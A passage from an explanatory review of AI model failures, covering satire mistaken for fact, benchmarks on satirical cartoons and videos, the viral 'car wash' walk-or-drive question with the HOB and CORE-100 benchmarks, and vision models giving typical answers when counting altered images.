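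Its design may have made that failure more likely. A summariser that has to rely on its sources must sometimes follow them even when they contradict what it learned in training, which is useful when the training data is out of date but harmful when the source is satire. So the model may have learned the relevant facts in training and not used them. Willison calls gullibility "a fundamental trait" of all language models, but a few bad summaries can't show whether the model would have called the claim true if someone had asked it directly.

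To find the cause, a tester could give the same model the same article twice, once under The Onion's name and once under the software company's. If the model recognised the joke only under The Onion's name, the original error came mainly from not knowing the article's source. If it repeated the advice both times, it had misread the article. Asking the model whether people should eat rocks, without showing it any article, would then test whether it knew they shouldn't. Google's post included no such comparison.

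Lost provenance explains the glue answer less well. The same forum may contain both expert advice and jokes, so its name reveals little about whether a particular comment is serious. Readers have to judge from the comment's style and from what they know about glue. Google listed misreading "a nuance of language" among the usual causes of wrong overviews, along with misreading queries and a lack of good information.

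Google's remedies mostly controlled what the language model received and when it answered. The company improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited satire and humour as sources, restricted the use of forum posts where they could mislead, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query. These changes can prevent many bad answers without making the model better at understanding jokes. However, software still has to recognise satire to filter it out. A list of satirical publishers would catch an article on The Onion's own site, but not a copy on a geological company's website.

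Google also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries produced an overview that violated its content policies. Those policies cover harmful, obscene and similar material, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI Overviews presented a joke as fact.

### Tests with satirical pictures

A cartoon can make its source irrelevant by showing both the ordinary situation and the joke. *YesBut* (Nandy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on images with two halves, where the half marked "Yes" shows a normal situation and the half marked "But" undercuts it. In one example, someone sends the message "wish you were here", and the other half shows the sender sitting on a toilet.

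The researchers collected 283 such drawings from an account on X. Annotators described each half, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 redrew the halves as flat or three-dimensional stick figures. Combining old and new halves brought the total to 2,547 images, of which 1,084 were satirical and 1,463 were not.

In detection, the models had to decide whether an image was satirical. In explanation, they had to say why it was funny or satirical. In completion, each of the 150 questions showed one half of an image and gave two options for the other. Nandy and colleagues also tried detection and explanation on 119 satirical photographs. The table gives the results, in percentages, for models from 2023 without step-by-step reasoning. F1 combines the share of satirical images a model found with the share of its "satirical" verdicts that were right.

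| Model | Detection: accuracy | Detection: F1 | Completion | Photographs called satirical | Photographs explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 53.7 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 18.5 | 22.7 |
| Kosmos-2 | 42.6 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 66.4 | 10.9 |
| MiniGPT4 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 40.0 | 52.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 46.2 |
| Gemini | 50.8 | 48.3 | 61.1 | 80.7 | 19.3 |

A program that always answered "not satirical" would score 57.4% on detection (1,463 of 2,547 images). No model reached that, even with step-by-step reasoning. Kosmos-2 had the highest F1, but its 59.7% F1 and 42.6% accuracy are the scores a program would get by always answering "satirical". Together, the two scores show that Kosmos-2 called every image satirical, though Nandy and colleagues credit its F1 to a superior ability to connect words with parts of an image.

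GPT-4 distinguished slightly between satirical and non-satirical images. Its scores imply that it called about 64% of the satirical images satirical, and about 51% of the others. On the completion task, which had 150 two-way questions, guessing would typically score between about 42% and 58%. Only GPT-4 and Gemini scored above that range, and only slightly.

However, the detection test is a poor measure of whether a model recognises satire. The instructions told models to answer yes only if the image was "EXTREMELY funny", so a model that found a cartoon mildly satirical should have answered no. DALL-E 3 drew at least one half of every non-satirical image. A single graduate student decided which combinations of halves still worked as jokes, so a model could lose marks for disagreeing with that student about a stick-figure drawing. The researchers reported no human baseline for this task.

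The photographs give clearer evidence, since every one was satirical and people checked the explanations. GPT-4 called 93% of them satirical but explained only 46% correctly. In a separate check of 30 images from the main set, the best model's explanations were correct 40 percentage points less often than explanations written by people.

*CaRGo-T* (Nandy, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the detection test with GPT-4o on nearly the same images. The model's accuracy was 42.6% and its F1 59.7%, so it too called almost every image satirical. Six worked examples raised accuracy to 44.9%. Having the model first write out the causes and effects in the picture as computer code raised it to 45.6%, still far below the score for always answering no. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the newest OpenAI model it tested dates from 2024.

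*Cracking the Code of Juxtaposition* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced another benchmark named YesBut, which also uses contradictory two-panel comics. Its tasks increase in difficulty, from describing what the panels literally show to interpreting the story they tell together. The best models of the time still struggled. The range of tasks lets researchers examine whether a model misses the joke because it misreads the drawing or because it doesn't connect the two panels.

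### Seeing the elements and seeing the contradiction

One YesBut cartoon shows expensive limited-edition football boots, then a player kicking the ball wide of the goal. To get the joke, a model has to recognize that the ball missed, but even if it identifies everything in the cartoon, it may fail to infer that the boots didn't help.

One way to separate these failures is to give the model a written description instead of the picture. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) did this with New Yorker cartoons in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*. Even with detailed descriptions, people preferred human-written explanations to GPT-4's in more than two-thirds of comparisons, so better image recognition alone would not have closed the gap. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) also uses written descriptions, so its scores don't show how well a model would have found the visual clues by itself.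 The scores are also upper bounds, because the automatic grader was slightly lenient.

*SatireDecoder* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach and kept the pictures, but gave the models help with them. One program lists the objects in each half of a YesBut image, another captions each half, and a language model notes the differences. The vision-language model receives all of this along with the image, then lists the objects itself, describes the scenes and explains the satire.

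The system repeats this at several temperatures and keeps the run whose descriptions agree best with those of the helper programs. For objects, it measures agreement as

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on either. The selection never considers whether the explanation of the joke is any good. Three people judged the explanations of 100 images. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, in percentages.

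| Version | Satire explained correctly | Faithful to the objects shown |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA alone | 25.7 | 26.3 |
| With the full system | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| Without the object lists | 50.3 | 38.3 |
| Without the captions | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| Without the notes on differences | 54.0 | 42.7 |
| Without the selection of the best run | 43.3 | 47.3 |

Choosing the run with the best descriptions raised the share of correct explanations from 43.3% to 62.3%. This is good evidence that LLaVA often failed to explain the joke because it had misidentified what was in the picture. For the football cartoon, LLaVA on its own described boots on a pedestal, and only the full system identified that the ball had missed the goal. The notes on differences also helped, so some of the improvement may have come from pointing out the contradiction. A sample of 100 images is too small to establish which kind of help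 mattered most.

The full system helped a stronger model less. Qwen2.5-VL, released in 2025, explained 61.3% of the images correctly by itself and 71.3% with the system. The tests also cover only cartoons with a fixed structure, where the model does not have to work out whether there is a joke or which two halves to compare.

In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 short social-media videos that seem trivial or nonsensical but have an intended meaning. Their benchmark, DrivelHub+, includes satire, irony, wordplay and other humour. Five people watched every video, wrote down what it meant and then agreed on an explanation. They also recorded whether the meaning depended on the sound, the on-screen text, the picture or some combination.

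To test how much the explanations depended on seeing the video, the researchers transcribed the speech, extracted the on-screen text and gave both to a language model without any pictures or sound. The table compares this model with a related one, Qwen3-Omni without its reasoning mode, which received the full video. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model scored each explanation out of 12, deducting points for made-up details, vagueness and mere description.

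| Input | All 1,000 videos | Point in the sound (650) | Sound and picture (183) | On-screen text (109) | Text and picture (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 4.98 | 5.40 | 4.11 | 4.71 | 3.38 |
| Transcript only | 3.15 | 4.18 | 2.60 | −0.39 | −0.76 |
| On-screen text only | 2.17 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 3.63 | 0.92 |
| Transcript and on-screen text | 4.00 | 4.64 | 2.78 | 3.63 | 0.95 |

With the words alone, models reached 80% of their score on the full video, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a model understands what people say and write. That fell to 28% when the point depended on text and picture together. The negative scores came from models that were given a transcript without the joke and made up a meaning. As with the rock answer, the system lacked the evidence it needed to recognise the joke and gave a confident reading anyway.

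All eight systems scored 2 to 18 percentage points lower on the 235 videos that required the picture. The human baseline showed no such gap, so these videos were not simply harder to interpret.

In one of them, an artist has a sheet of paper upright, sees the person he is about to draw and turns the paper sideways. The turn conveys the joke, which is that the sitter is too wide for a portrait format. The models could describe the scene, and one wrote at length about the shirts, the easel and the background, but none mentioned the turn.

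### Current scores and fluent explanations

Qwen3-Omni with its reasoning mode on scored highest on DrivelHub+. Its explanations matched the human interpretation for 61.4% of the videos, compared with 56.5% without reasoning. The lowest score of any system was 6.1%. The human baseline was 99.7%, but Wang and colleagues had dropped videos on which the annotators could not agree, which makes a high human score more likely. They tested only open models because companies can change a commercial system or connect it to undisclosed tools, so the benchmark has no scores for the leading commercial models of 2026.

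The survey *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (July 2026) also finds that models are better at recognising what is in a comic or meme than at interpreting it. GPT-4o scored 82.3% at choosing captions for New Yorker cartoons, well ahead of the other models in the survey, while people scored 94.0%. That is a much better result than on YesBut, but picking a caption from a list is easier than explaining a joke, and GPT-4o is now an old model. One reasoning mode raised accuracy at detecting dark humour from 49.4% to 66.4%, but reasoning modes did not help consistently across tasks.

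A well-written explanation is weak evidence that a model understood a joke. *Humor in Pixels* (2025), a benchmark of online comics, includes one in which a character wonders how a performer always escaped from handcuffs and gets the reply "Backslashes?" The pun is that programmers put a backslash before a character to "escape" it, so that software treats it as ordinary text. Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote that the comic was about the frustrations of learning to code and that the punchline was unexpected, an explanation that would fit almost any comic for programmers.

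Automatic graders may reward this kind of answer. Wang and colleagues had a second model, a version of Qwen3-Omni, grade the same explanations. It accepted 71.3% of those from MiniCPM-o, whose answers averaged 321 words, while Gemini accepted 6.1%. The second grader tended to give longer answers higher scores. In a check on 200 pairs of explanations, Gemini agreed with a human judge 68% of the time and the second grader 41%. The best system scored 61.4% when Gemini graded it and 80.5% with the second grader.

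A correct explanation doesn't prove that a model read the picture properly. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, judges found Qwen2.5-VL's explanations correct in 61.3% of cases but faithful to the objects shown in only 54.3%. In at least 7% of their judgements, they must therefore have accepted the interpretation but rejected the description of the picture. The model may have guessed the point from part of the image, or from its knowledge of what such cartoons usually mock.

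Conversely, a model that can't explain a joke may still have information about it. Wang and colleagues tested whether models could match a written interpretation to the right video among 1,000 by comparing the models' internal representations of the text and the videos. Qwen2.5-Omni ranked the right video first 18.2% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. A version trained further on matching reached 83.5%. The original model evidently had some of the relevant information, but the extra training may have added more, and a match can also rely on details that the video and the text happen to share.

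A more demanding test would change the detail that makes the joke and ask the model again. If the footballer in the expensive boots scores, the cartoon is no longer satirical, and a model that understood the original should recognize this. YesBut's non-satirical images are a rough version of this test, since many are redrawings in which the joke no longer works. GPT-4o called nearly all of them satirical. The flawed instructions and labels make that result hard to interpret, but it is still a reason to be cautious about tests that only ask a model why something is funny, because that question reveals that there is a joke.

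## Unstated physical requirements: the car wash question

An implicit constraint is an unstated requirement that any correct answer to a question must meet. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. The implicit constraint is that the car must be at the car wash, so he should drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

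To answer the car wash question, a model only has to supply a fact so obvious that people rarely write it down, just as they rarely mention that "strawberry" contains an r. The question contains no false claim, unlike the satirical article about eating rocks.

### Opper's test and its human baseline

Four days after the Mastodon post, the company Opper published a test of 53 models. Opper sells access to many developers' models, along with tools for improving their answers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are unreliable without help. In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model received the question with no other instructions and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On one pass, 42 models chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times.

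| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

The overall success rate hardly changed with repetition, from 21% (11 of 53) to 20% (106 of 530), although Wunderlich wrote that the results got worse. But six of the 11 models that passed at first didn't do so consistently. With only ten runs per model, a perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69%, and a score of zero with a rate as high as 31%. The results therefore don't establish Wunderlich's claim that 33 of the models have no access to the correct answer.

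Some models also chose correctly for bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first pass, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still chose "walk".

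Opper's article says that any human instinctively knows the answer. To check, Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects judgements from people online, ask about 10,000 people the same question with the same two options. Only 71.5% chose "drive".

With so many participants, sampling error is less than one percentage point, so the result refutes the claim that anyone would get the question right, at least when people answer by pressing one of two buttons. Some participants probably skimmed the question or pressed a button at random, so the result doesn't show that more than a quarter of them were unaware that a car has to be at the car wash. But random pressing can hardly explain all the errors, because half of random presses would be "drive", so about 57% of participants would have had to press at random to produce this score.

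Seven of the 53 models beat the human score over ten runs. Wunderlich puts 48 models below it, but his own results give 46, including GPT-5 at 70%. However, the human and model scores measure different things. GPT-5's 70% is how often one model answered the same question correctly, while the human score is the share of thousands of people who answered correctly when asked once. Most of those people might have answered correctly every time if asked repeatedly. The models also had to give a reason for their answer, which the people did not.

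### How distance determines the answer

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of the question lead models to the wrong answer. The paper appeared in March, and they later rewrote it around new experiments from July, which qualify or overturn several of the original conclusions.

The March version examined six open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download, so researchers can read off the probability of each answer directly. Four were versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the others were Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For a question x, the researchers defined a decision score:

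s(x) = log p(walk | x) − log p(drive | x)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally probable, and a positive score means walking is more probable. The models' average scores across six wordings of the question ranged from 2.2, where walking is about nine times as probable as driving, to 13.8, where it is about a million times as probable. Every model gave walking, the wrong answer, a higher probability for every wording. The researchers measured these probabilities immediately after the question and the word "Final:", so the scores apply to answers given without any reasoning.

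They then changed one part of the question at a time and measured how far the score moved, a method called occlusion:

A(z) = s(x with part z changed) − s(x)

The paper changes the distance and the goal of washing the car in three ways: masking the words, replacing them with neutral ones, or reversing their meaning. Its best-known result, that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as the goal, comes only from reversing the meaning. The table gives the ratio for each method, with the first two columns calculated from the paper's rounded averages.

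| Model | Words masked | Neutral words | Meaning reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 7.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41 | 19 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12 | 6.4 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3 | 2.2 | 14.4 |

The distance mattered more than the goal in every case, but how much more depends heavily on the method. A large shift is unsurprising when a short distance is changed to a long one, because a long distance is a good reason to drive on any errand. The goal also had some effect on the models' answers. Changing it moved Qwen3-4B's score by 3.5 to 7.5 towards walking, which is the right direction, since someone who no longer wants the car washed has less reason to take it.

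The researchers also tested trips to a car wash and a coffee shop at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For the coffee shop, the score should fall from above zero to below it in an S-shaped curve as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be a flat line below zero, because the car has to be there at any distance.

| | Car wash, 10 m | Car wash, 100 km | Coffee shop, 10 m | Coffee shop, 100 km |
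|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoner | Drive | Drive | Walk | Drive |
| The six models | Walk | Drive | Walk | Drive |

All six models produced S-shaped curves for both trips. For the car wash, they switched from walking to driving at distances between about 800 metres (Qwen3-4B) and 3 kilometres (GPT-OSS-20B). The car wash curves lay below the coffee shop curves by an average of 1.9 to 13.4 points, depending on the model, so the March paper went too far in calling the response to distance independent of context. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored only 2.4 at 10 metres, so the goal had brought this model fairly close to the right answer. The revised paper more accurately describes distance as setting the decision and the goal as only shifting it.

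The same models often handled other requirements. Five of the six correctly chose a courthouse over a copy shop for certified documents as the price varied, and four accounted for the fact that a person can't carry a sofa home on foot, even a short distance.

### The Heuristic Override Benchmark

To test more situations, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions. Most combine a tempting cue with an unstated requirement. An option may be close, quick or cheap, or its name may sound suitable, as when a driver considers a petrol station for new tyres. The researchers put each question to 14 models ten times and had Qwen3-32B grade the roughly 70,000 answers. Under their strict criterion, a model passed a question only if all ten answers were correct.

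| Type of requirement | Example | Strict score, average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 44.4% |
| Procedure | The shop must still be open | 52.9% |
| Scope | The business must offer the service | 62.6% |
| Validity | The car must not have a flat tyre | 67.0% |
| Capability | The person must be able to carry the load | 71.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 74.6%, and Qwen3-32B the lowest, 49.6%. The scoring is strict because a model must answer correctly on all ten tries, which a model with a 95% chance of being right on each try would do only 60% of the time. Gemini was right on 86.0% of individual tries.

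The overall score also mixes different kinds of question. Only 142 of the 500 are basic questions in which an unstated requirement applies, and another 141 are rewrites that remove the requirement. The rest vary the cue or the wording, or serve as controls. In the revised paper, Li and colleagues warn that the overall score does not measure how well a model resists a misleading cue. On the 142 basic questions, Gemini's strict score was 84.5%. Presence was still the hardest requirement, with an average of 61.5% of individual answers correct, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the others. Llama 4 Scout got 29.4% of its presence answers right, and Gemini got 91.1%.

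Weakening the cue seemed to help. On 19 matched scenarios, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one. But in the car wash scenario, the weak cue puts the car wash about two miles away, so a model that considered only distance would also have improved by choosing to drive.

### Removing the requirement

A model that answers "drive" may have inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or it may just be biased towards driving. A tester can separate these explanations with a minimal pair, which is two questions that differ in one feature, so that a change in the answer can be traced to that feature. In HOB's altered version, the user is picking up a gift card from the car wash counter, five minutes away. The car no longer has to be there, so the expected answer is to walk.

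Twelve of the 14 models did worse on the altered questions, and only the two GPT-OSS models improved. The average strict score fell from 69.2% to 51.2%, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 66.9% to 28.4%. Li and colleagues call this pattern conservative bias, a tendency to choose the more demanding option whether or not the situation requires it. A model that always chose the more demanding option would score 100% on the original questions without identifying any requirement, so a high score on those questions alone is weak evidence of reasoning.

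HOB's pairs are weak evidence of how large this bias is. The questions in each pair differed in length by an average of 10.2 words, and only four of the 100 pairs the researchers audited met their later standards for length and similarity. Human graders also agreed with the automatic grader less often on the altered questions (75% to 87%) than on the others (89% to 97%). Finally, walking to the car wash is a more serious error than driving to collect a gift card, because only the first defeats the purpose of the trip.

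For the revised paper, the researchers built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs whose two versions differ in length by at most two words. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five preferred one action with the requirement and the other action without it. They tested ten models in July 2026, asking each question seven times, and calculated each model's selectivity:

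S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the demanding option when the requirement is active, and p_R is how often it does so when the requirement has been removed. A model that always chooses the demanding option scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The table gives results for six of the models, with selectivity calculated from the two accuracy columns.

| Model | Correct with requirement | Correct without it | Selectivity | Correct on presence requirements |
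|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 0.82 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 0.71 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 0.41 | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it chose the demanding option in 18% of its answers when that option was no longer necessary. Its usual answer still changed correctly in 81 of the 100 pairs, which a blanket preference for caution can't explain. So the better models were responding to the requirements, though less precisely than their scores on the original questions suggest. The human raters' selectivity was 0.87, which is slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which pairs to keep.

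All the models applied requirements that no longer held, about equally often for every type of requirement. When they missed a requirement, it was usually that something had to be present. For example, when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time, even though the car has to be there.

### Whether the models already have the knowledge

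The March paper concluded that the models had knowledge of the requirements but did not apply it. Its main evidence was that a small hint raised the average strict score from 59.2% to 74.5%. In the car wash question, the hint was that the user wanted the car washed "at the car wash".

The size of that gain is uncertain because the hinted questions differed from the others in more than the hint, and the 142 basic questions, which also had no hint, averaged 69.2%. CORE-100 provides a cleaner comparison by adding either a clause that states the requirement or an irrelevant clause of similar length. Stating the requirement raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and at most 7 for the other models. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect.

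These models can evidently use a requirement once it is in the prompt. But telling the model that the couch is too heavy to carry gives it the step it had missed, so the improvement doesn't show that the model could have produced that step itself.

Asking a model to list the conditions for achieving the goal before it answers is a better test, because the prompt doesn't name the missing condition. In HOB, this raised GPT-5.4's overall strict score from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%, but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's almost unchanged. GPT-5.4 improved both on questions where the requirement applied and on questions where it no longer did. Llama improved only on questions where it no longer applied. On the questions where it did apply, which the prompt was meant to help with, Llama's score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

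The benefit mostly disappeared on CORE-100. The researchers tried three prompts on four models: thinking step by step, listing preconditions and breaking the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, a small one of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 with the goal broken into steps. Listing preconditions raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions with an active requirement by 0.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4's only errors without the prompt were on the 16 presence questions, so its accuracy on those can have risen by only two or three points, unless its accuracy on other questions fell. Even when told to list what the goal required, it missed about half of the presence requirements.

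Other evidence supports the March conclusion for particular models. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question with a prompt that made it reason in a fixed structure. The model chose "drive" in all 100 trials. When the researchers put the same structure inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it chose "drive" in 6 of 20 trials with the first and none of 20 with the second. Sonnet 4.6 could therefore find the requirement, but often failed to when it had other instructions to follow. Seven answers to the first longer prompt mentioned the requirement, but only two of those recommended driving.

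In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. The 1,145 requests in their benchmark, SaliTrap, are impossible to carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite a calculation. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request in 44.0% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, recognising the problem and declining in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. These rates do not reflect everyday performance, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed.

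Wu and colleagues then took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Each model answered more than 90% of them correctly. They conclude that the failures come from suppressed knowledge, not missing knowledge. But they retested only cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so the model was bound to have some of the knowledge. For DeepSeek-R1, cases in which the model never mentioned the problem were more than twice as common.

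Extra reasoning helps some models, but not reliably. Turning off Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning mode lowered its overall HOB score from 74.6% to 58.4%, and asking it to list preconditions brought the score back up to 71.2%. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that failed were typically small or had their reasoning switched off. Opper's results don't fit this well. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right ten times out of ten, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never.

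### BrainBench

In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. One category covers physical requirements like the one in the car wash question. In one question, someone needs a boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore and asks whether to walk or sail.

Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning had the highest overall score, 80.3%, while GPT-4o and its smaller version both scored 39.7%. The hardest categories were physical requirements and wrong vantage points, where a person couldn't see something from the place described. Both averaged 40.0%. GPT-4o got none of the physical requirements questions right, and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning got 73%. The same models averaged 95.0% on questions about exponential growth, which Tang suggests they may have seen often in training.

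The category results are based on few answers. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the published totals are out of 300 per model, which implies three runs. With three runs, each model gave only 15 answers per category. Extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on physical requirements by 6.7 percentage points, or one answer, and raised GPT-5.4's by 13.3 points, or two answers.

BrainBench supports HOB's finding that presence requirements are unusually hard, but its 40.0% is the share of individual answers that were correct, so it isn't directly comparable with HOB's strict score of 44.4%. Tang says any child could answer the questions, but didn't test any people. Opper's human result is a good reason not to assume the claim is true.

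### Is the question unfair?

Some people on social media blamed the question for being unclear. A fuller version of this objection is that someone who asks whether to walk or drive usually regards both as possible. A cooperative listener might therefore assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the trip has some other purpose, because otherwise the question would hardly be worth asking. On this view, "walk" is a reasonable answer.

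The objection has some support. More than a quarter of Rapidata's participants also chose "walk". When Li and colleagues built CORE-100, the car wash scenario was one of 15 that failed validation by human raters even after a rewrite. The paper doesn't specify whether the problem was with the original question or its altered version.

But this defence doesn't fit the models' explanations, which typically cited the short distance, the fuel saved and the benefit to the environment, not a belief that the car was already there. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, without explaining how the car would get there. The defence also doesn't explain the failures on CORE-100's presence questions, which the researchers kept only because people agreed on the answers. A model could ask what the user means, but Hay thought constant questions like this would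 quickly annoy people.

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that the car wash question no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and "It's been learned". The article reports no retest. The newest models in these studies include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Li and colleagues tested in July. Those tests didn't use the original question, so they can't confirm her claim. Li and colleagues caution that exposure to the viral question may have raised some models' scores on similar questions.

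## Unusual images: seeing and drawing the typical case

Many models answered the car wash question as if it were an ordinary question about a short trip. They make a similar mistake with pictures. Nearly every photograph of a chicken shows two legs, and a vision-language model shown a picture of a three-legged chicken will often answer that the bird has two. Many image generators also default to the typical case, drawing a clock that shows 10:10 when the user asks for 2:35.

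Reading and drawing need separate explanations because a model reading a picture has the evidence in its input, while one drawing a picture usually has only the words of the request and what it learned in training.

### Extra legs and stripes

For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made images of familiar things with one element changed, such as a puma with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. People checked the images and rejected unclear ones. The researchers then asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

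On 66 unaltered images, all five models identified the subject and gave the usual count every time. On the main test set, their average accuracy was 17.05%. The last column of the table shows how often they gave the answer that would normally be right.

| Subject | Change | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | One element changed | 6.1% | 93.0% |
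| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered to reverse the answer | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The overall average slightly overstates the models' accuracy because it includes the illusions, which came with yes-or-no questions and were half in their original form. Accuracy was 78% on the original illusions and 24% on the altered ones. The average for the other six subjects is 11.4%. The score for game boards is weaker evidence than the score for animals, because a person might also miscount the lines on a Go board that has 20 instead of 19.

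The grids were new designs, so the models could not have memorized them in training. Yet more than half of their wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. The picture itself can therefore determine what a model treats as typical.

Two newer models did little better on animals. GPT-5 counted the legs correctly 4.8% of the time and Grok-4 2.6%, although GPT-5 reached 84.7% on chess pieces.

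### Separating memory from perception

Each original image and its altered version form a minimal pair. A model can get the ordinary puma right by counting its legs or by remembering that pumas have four, so it could score 100% on such images without looking at the legs. The altered puma has five legs, so a model that counts correctly will answer "five", while one that relies on memory will answer "four". Any other number suggests a miscount. The many answers of "four" are therefore good evidence that the models relied on what they knew about pumas.

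Clearer wording improved accuracy only slightly. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be read as a question about the species, an ambiguity that "Count the legs of this animal" avoids. Across all the subjects, this second kind of wording raised average accuracy from 16.5% to 17.7%. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible added 1.9 percentage points.

It is harder to establish whether the models had detected the extra leg, because a person who couldn't make out the legs would also guess four. To test this, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The encoder converts an image into numbers for the language model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3% of the time. The complete model scored 49.7%, because it answered "four" for almost every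 animal. The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder has detected.

The result is suggestive, but the same model distinguished four plain rectangles from five only about 66% of the time, so it counted poorly even when the image showed no familiar animal. An image editor had also added the extra leg to each five-legged animal, and the classifier may have detected traces of the editing.

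A test with hints shows that memory was only part of the problem for o4-mini, one of the five main models. Vo and colleagues showed it a four-legged animal and a five-legged animal, both labelled, and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, so most of its answers were now neither the usual number nor the right one. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8% with the same hints. However, about three quarters of the test animals had five legs, so it could have improved by copying the number from the example.

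Removing the background from the images reduced answers that fit the typical case by 41 percentage points but raised accuracy by only 21, so other mistakes replaced about half of the abandoned answers. The models both relied too much on memory and counted badly.

The legs were clear enough for a suitably trained model to detect. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, can return the position of each leg it finds. Counting those positions gave the right answer for 74.4% of the altered animals.

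### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

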